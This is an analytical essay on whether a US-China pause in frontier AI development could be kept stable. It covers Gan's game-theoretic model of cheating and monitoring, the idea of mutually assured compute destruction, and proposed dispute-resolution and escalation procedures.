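Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project. With this formula, they imply that about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. If the gap is 100 points, the follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, of which only 3.4 come from its own research. It closes 69 points in the first six months. The other 31 take six more months because there is less and less to copy, so a leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests.

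In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves and as compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. If the follower began a secret project a year into the pause, its own research would therefore run twice as fast as if it had begun on the first day, even though the gap between the two countries' declared systems would be the same.

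### When both countries would keep a pause

Whether anyone cheats depends on how much each country values the possible outcomes. Gan gives both countries the same values:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the other country cheats | 0.6 |

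If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

While someone is cheating, inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one discovery within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires m to be about 0.032, so inspectors would take about 31 months on average to discover a secret project.

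Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains by avoiding a race. Both will keep the pause only if:

ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

B is the value of successful cheating, C the value of a pause that both keep, R the value of a race, and η the cost of monitoring. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. Gan sets η at 27, so the right side is 1.5/27, or 0.056. The condition then holds only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

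| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls to the critical window at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would prefer to race. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

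Halving the cost of monitoring makes the pause supportable until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the end of the 36-month pause assumed in the example. If the cost doubled instead, the pause could not begin. If the leader took two months to respond by restarting its programme, the last supportable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

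If the follower promised to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors checked that it did, the pause would be extended to month 25.5. Safety research makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring.

### How much weight the dates can bear

These inputs are illustrative. The payoffs are derived from assumed values for survival and strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of those values. The model also assumes that every discovery is true and public, and it leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets.

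How long a pause is supportable depends heavily on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. Gan also tries the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the chance is 80%. At first, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and monitoring deters nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause is then supportable only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28%, avoiding a race is worth less, and the pause is supportable for about three days.

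Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot of danger. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, which would hardly satisfy a government that feared domination. To reduce that rate to 10% with a 12-month window, the parties would need six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what they would pay for.

A country may benefit from cheating even if its secret project doesn't win. Plan A gives such a project less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that starting one wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain by slowing the United States down while its own work continued. The objection is reasonable, but a country that cheated would still risk losing the benefits of the pause if its rival found out.

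### Why equality can shorten the window

Most limits on relative advantage are meant to bring the two countries closer together, but in Gan's model this can make a pause harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could begin, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

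The next table compares followers that are all six months behind the leader. Gan reports the speed of each follower's own research relative to the leader's. Squaring this relative speed gives the share of the leader's compute that would produce it, because research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
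|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

The follower in the main example is very weak. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading Chinese companies have a sixteenth as much compute as their American rivals, and in the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, China as a whole has about a fifth as much as the United States. If the follower instead has 7% to 18% of the leader's compute, which is closer to those estimates, a pause between the United States and China might last two and a half to eight months on Gan's other assumptions.

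This result depends heavily on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. In the main example, a follower that cheated for the whole 36 months would pass that level. But after the pause, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster. If what matters is building such AI first, this follower has little to gain by cheating.

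When two countries have equal compute and equally capable AI, a pause is fragile mainly if a small lead is enough to dominate. If any lead is enough, a country that cheats wins at once, and no amount of monitoring deters it. If the lead has to equal the first 12 months of progress at full speed, the pause can be sustained until month 12.4. If it has to equal 18 months of progress, the pause lasts until month 22.8, which is longer than in the main example.

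Equality may also change what each country expects from a race. The main example assumes that the two would share control equally afterwards, but a leader with far more chips would probably get more than half. If it gets 60%, the follower gains less by cooperating, and its critical window rises from 6.89 months to 11.15. A follower with 7% of the leader's compute would catch up in 9.1 months, which is less than the critical window, so no pause could begin. If its compute then rose to 18% of the leader's and it came to expect half the control, it would catch up in 7.6 months. That is above the critical window of 6.89, so a pause would become possible. Gan doesn't connect compute with control in this way, but if they are connected, greater equality can either help or hurt the chance of a pause.

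The window shrinks during the pause only because compute keeps growing, so the follower's catch-up time would stop falling if the agreement also froze both chip stocks. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would still be too close from the start. These are good reasons to combine a pause with a limit on chip growth, and to have monitoring in place before the limits close the gap between the parties.

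### Compute that a rival can destroy

Plan A lets chip stocks grow during the slowdown but makes the new chips easy to destroy. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten similar sabotage, but under Plan A the parties would arrange the means of destruction together.

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China could each hold kill switches for the other's new chips. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed, with the United States building in Mongolia, next to China, and China building in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would be left with about as many chips as it had before the deal.

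Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects to building so much compute. In the scenario, the world's stock grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. Companies would also have published powerful algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and anyone who broke the deal could start using them immediately.

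These speeds are probably too high. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps, such as an experiment that has to run for a week, can't be sped up with more compute. But even if speed rose only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which would still leave a government very little time to respond.

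Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work in that time. The other country might take days to detect the breach, and the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere in the meantime. It could also secretly disable the switches or send troops to defend its data centres. If European companies reached the frontier and some of their data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would also have to trust China to destroy those data centres.

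Forethought worries most that a country wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence prevents attacks because each side fears retaliation. Plan A needs countries to be willing to attack a cheat, and the same fear would discourage them. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then, these might make up most of both countries' economies.

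The reserves make the threat even less believable when the leader cheats. Forethought reports that in 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the reserves and China 8%. By enforcing the deal, China would increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. The United States might even see some benefit in a collapse, although it would lose more than 99.9% of its own compute. Reserves closer in size would fix this, but the United States would give up most of the lead it had kept as insurance.

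Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval once they detected a breach. This would conflict with the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 about human involvement in major military operations, and it would make a false alarm catastrophic. If monitoring of each of the two countries had a 2% chance of producing a false alarm every three months, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be 55%.

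A switch that stops the chips without damaging them would be much safer. Under Plan A, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. A country could withhold the messages for a few days, then start sending them again if it had made a mistake.

### Chips or software

thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the plan's authors offer mutually assured compute destruction as their answer to the worry about excess compute. Forethought accepts that they know about the danger. They agree that a collapse could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down, and one of them reports an estimate of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

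They still prefer to build more chips, partly because algorithms would leak to secret projects. Extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, developers could keep using models that reason in readable text, even if models with unreadable internal reasoning needed less compute.

Forethought leans towards having governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through software. It argues that they could add chips later if software progress proved too dangerous, whereas nobody would want to destroy chips that had become enormously valuable. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter replies that software is less predictable and harder to govern, since the two governments would have to agree on which research to allow.

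Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. A ban on new chips would stop Gan's response window from shrinking, but it would also preserve the American lead in compute. Forethought might welcome that, because it fears that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal collapsed. That fear applies to some degree to any term that narrows a lead, because the leader gives up part of its advantage immediately and depends on the agreement lasting long enough to be worth it.

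### Who decides what the chips may do

Plan A also lacks a procedure for settling disputes about which uses of compute are allowed. In the scenario, governments argue and bargain, and they prohibit a training practice if enough of them consider it unsafe, with the views of more powerful governments counting for more. Two countries that could wreck each other's economies would want to know what steps come before either does so, because without a procedure every serious disagreement about a training method could become a crisis.

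Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas experts could examine the same training run and disagree about whether it was dangerous. A government might also call a harmless run dangerous because it wanted to shut down a rival whose economy relied more heavily on AI.

One of the plan's authors has replied that they debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He argues that open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true once a deal exists, but it is less convincing as a reason to sign one, since each government would be putting its economy in immediate danger for protection against a less certain threat.

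A panel could settle narrow questions, like whether a run exceeded its ceiling or used a method that wasn't on an approved list. Neither government would be likely to let outsiders decide whether a new method was safe. The agreement needs a default for those cases, such as forbidding the method in large runs until both parties approve it. That default favours whichever party has less to gain from the method, so the parties will probably argue about it before they sign.

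The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how a default can prevent deadlock. A complaint could go to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers and an advisory board. If these steps failed, any of the other parties could notify the UN Security Council, and the earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

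The full sequence could take about 65 days. That would fit within Gan's critical window of 6.89 months if inspectors found the breach early. It would be useless against an intelligence explosion that took two weeks. A faster procedure would have to stop the disputed work first and examine it afterwards:

> A party that suspects a breach may require the other to stop a named training run. The other party shall save the work, stop the run within 24 hours and admit inspectors within 48 hours. A panel appointed before this agreement takes effect shall decide within 14 days whether the run broke the rules. If the run did not, the party that complained shall pay for the idle chips. If the panel reaches no decision, the run may resume only with both parties' consent.

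At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 H100s for 14 days would cost about $67 million. A government with a serious suspicion could afford that, but it would hesitate to complain every week. The last sentence favours caution, and a party could abuse it by having its own panel members block every decision. A tie-breaking chair, drawn by lot from a list of experts in third countries, would make this harder.

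### Responses short of ending the agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate clearly in advance how they would escalate. An agreement could set out a series of responses, so that a party didn't have to choose between ignoring a breach and ending the deal:

| Response | When it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Records don't match | A named office that must answer within 48 hours, and records to compare with its answer |
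| Special inspection | The explanation is inadequate | A right of entry that the host can't refuse, inspectors on call, and a way to cover unrelated secrets |
| Temporary stop | A run or site may be dangerous | A power to demand it before proof, a way to confirm that the chips are idle, and compensation for false complaints |
| Panel ruling | The parties dispute the facts | Members appointed in advance, a deadline and a default |
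| Withholding benefits | A confirmed breach isn't immediately dangerous | Payments, chips or services that the other party still wants |
| Matching the breach | A party has exceeded a numerical limit | Enough spare capacity to match it |
| Suspending the limits | A party refuses to stop, or repeats a serious breach | A programme that can restart quickly, and terms for returning to the agreement |
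| Disabling compute | A breakout is under way | Working switches, very strong evidence, and leaders who will accept the cost |

Some of these responses are much more useful to one party than the other. Suppose both countries have a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents, the leader goes up to 12 million, and the follower has only 8 million. Permission to exceed the ceiling by the same amount is worthless to the follower. A right to make the leader switch off the extra 2 million, or a deposit that the leader forfeits, would help it more.

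Withholding benefits also favours the leader, because the leader usually supplies the money, models or chips and the follower has little to withhold. The follower could negotiate for its own way to respond to a breach, such as control over some of the leader's data centres in the follower's territory.

Suspension is also harder for a follower to use. If the leader has been cheating for months, the follower may never catch up after restarting. Gan's main example assumes that a follower has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. When Gan instead lets that window shrink as compute grows, and treats 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader as decisive, the pause is supportable only until month 12.4 rather than 18.9. The agreement should therefore let the follower respond earlier, and on weaker evidence, than the leader.

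Deadlines should also get shorter over time. In Gan's example, discovering a breach after ten months is soon enough if the cheating begins on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the cheating begins a year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months, so ten months is too late. If the leader also needs two months to restart, inspectors and the panel have a combined 6.6 months to do their work. A treaty could require the parties to recalculate the time available every six months and to inspect more often as it shrinks.

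A party that suspends one limit shouldn't automatically suspend everything. If a country exceeds its chip ceiling, its rival might build more chips while both continue to admit inspectors and report accidents. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages. After a serious breach, the parties could go back one stage, then return once inspectors had confirmed that the breach was over. Inspections should continue throughout the suspension, because that is when each side most needs to know what the other is building.
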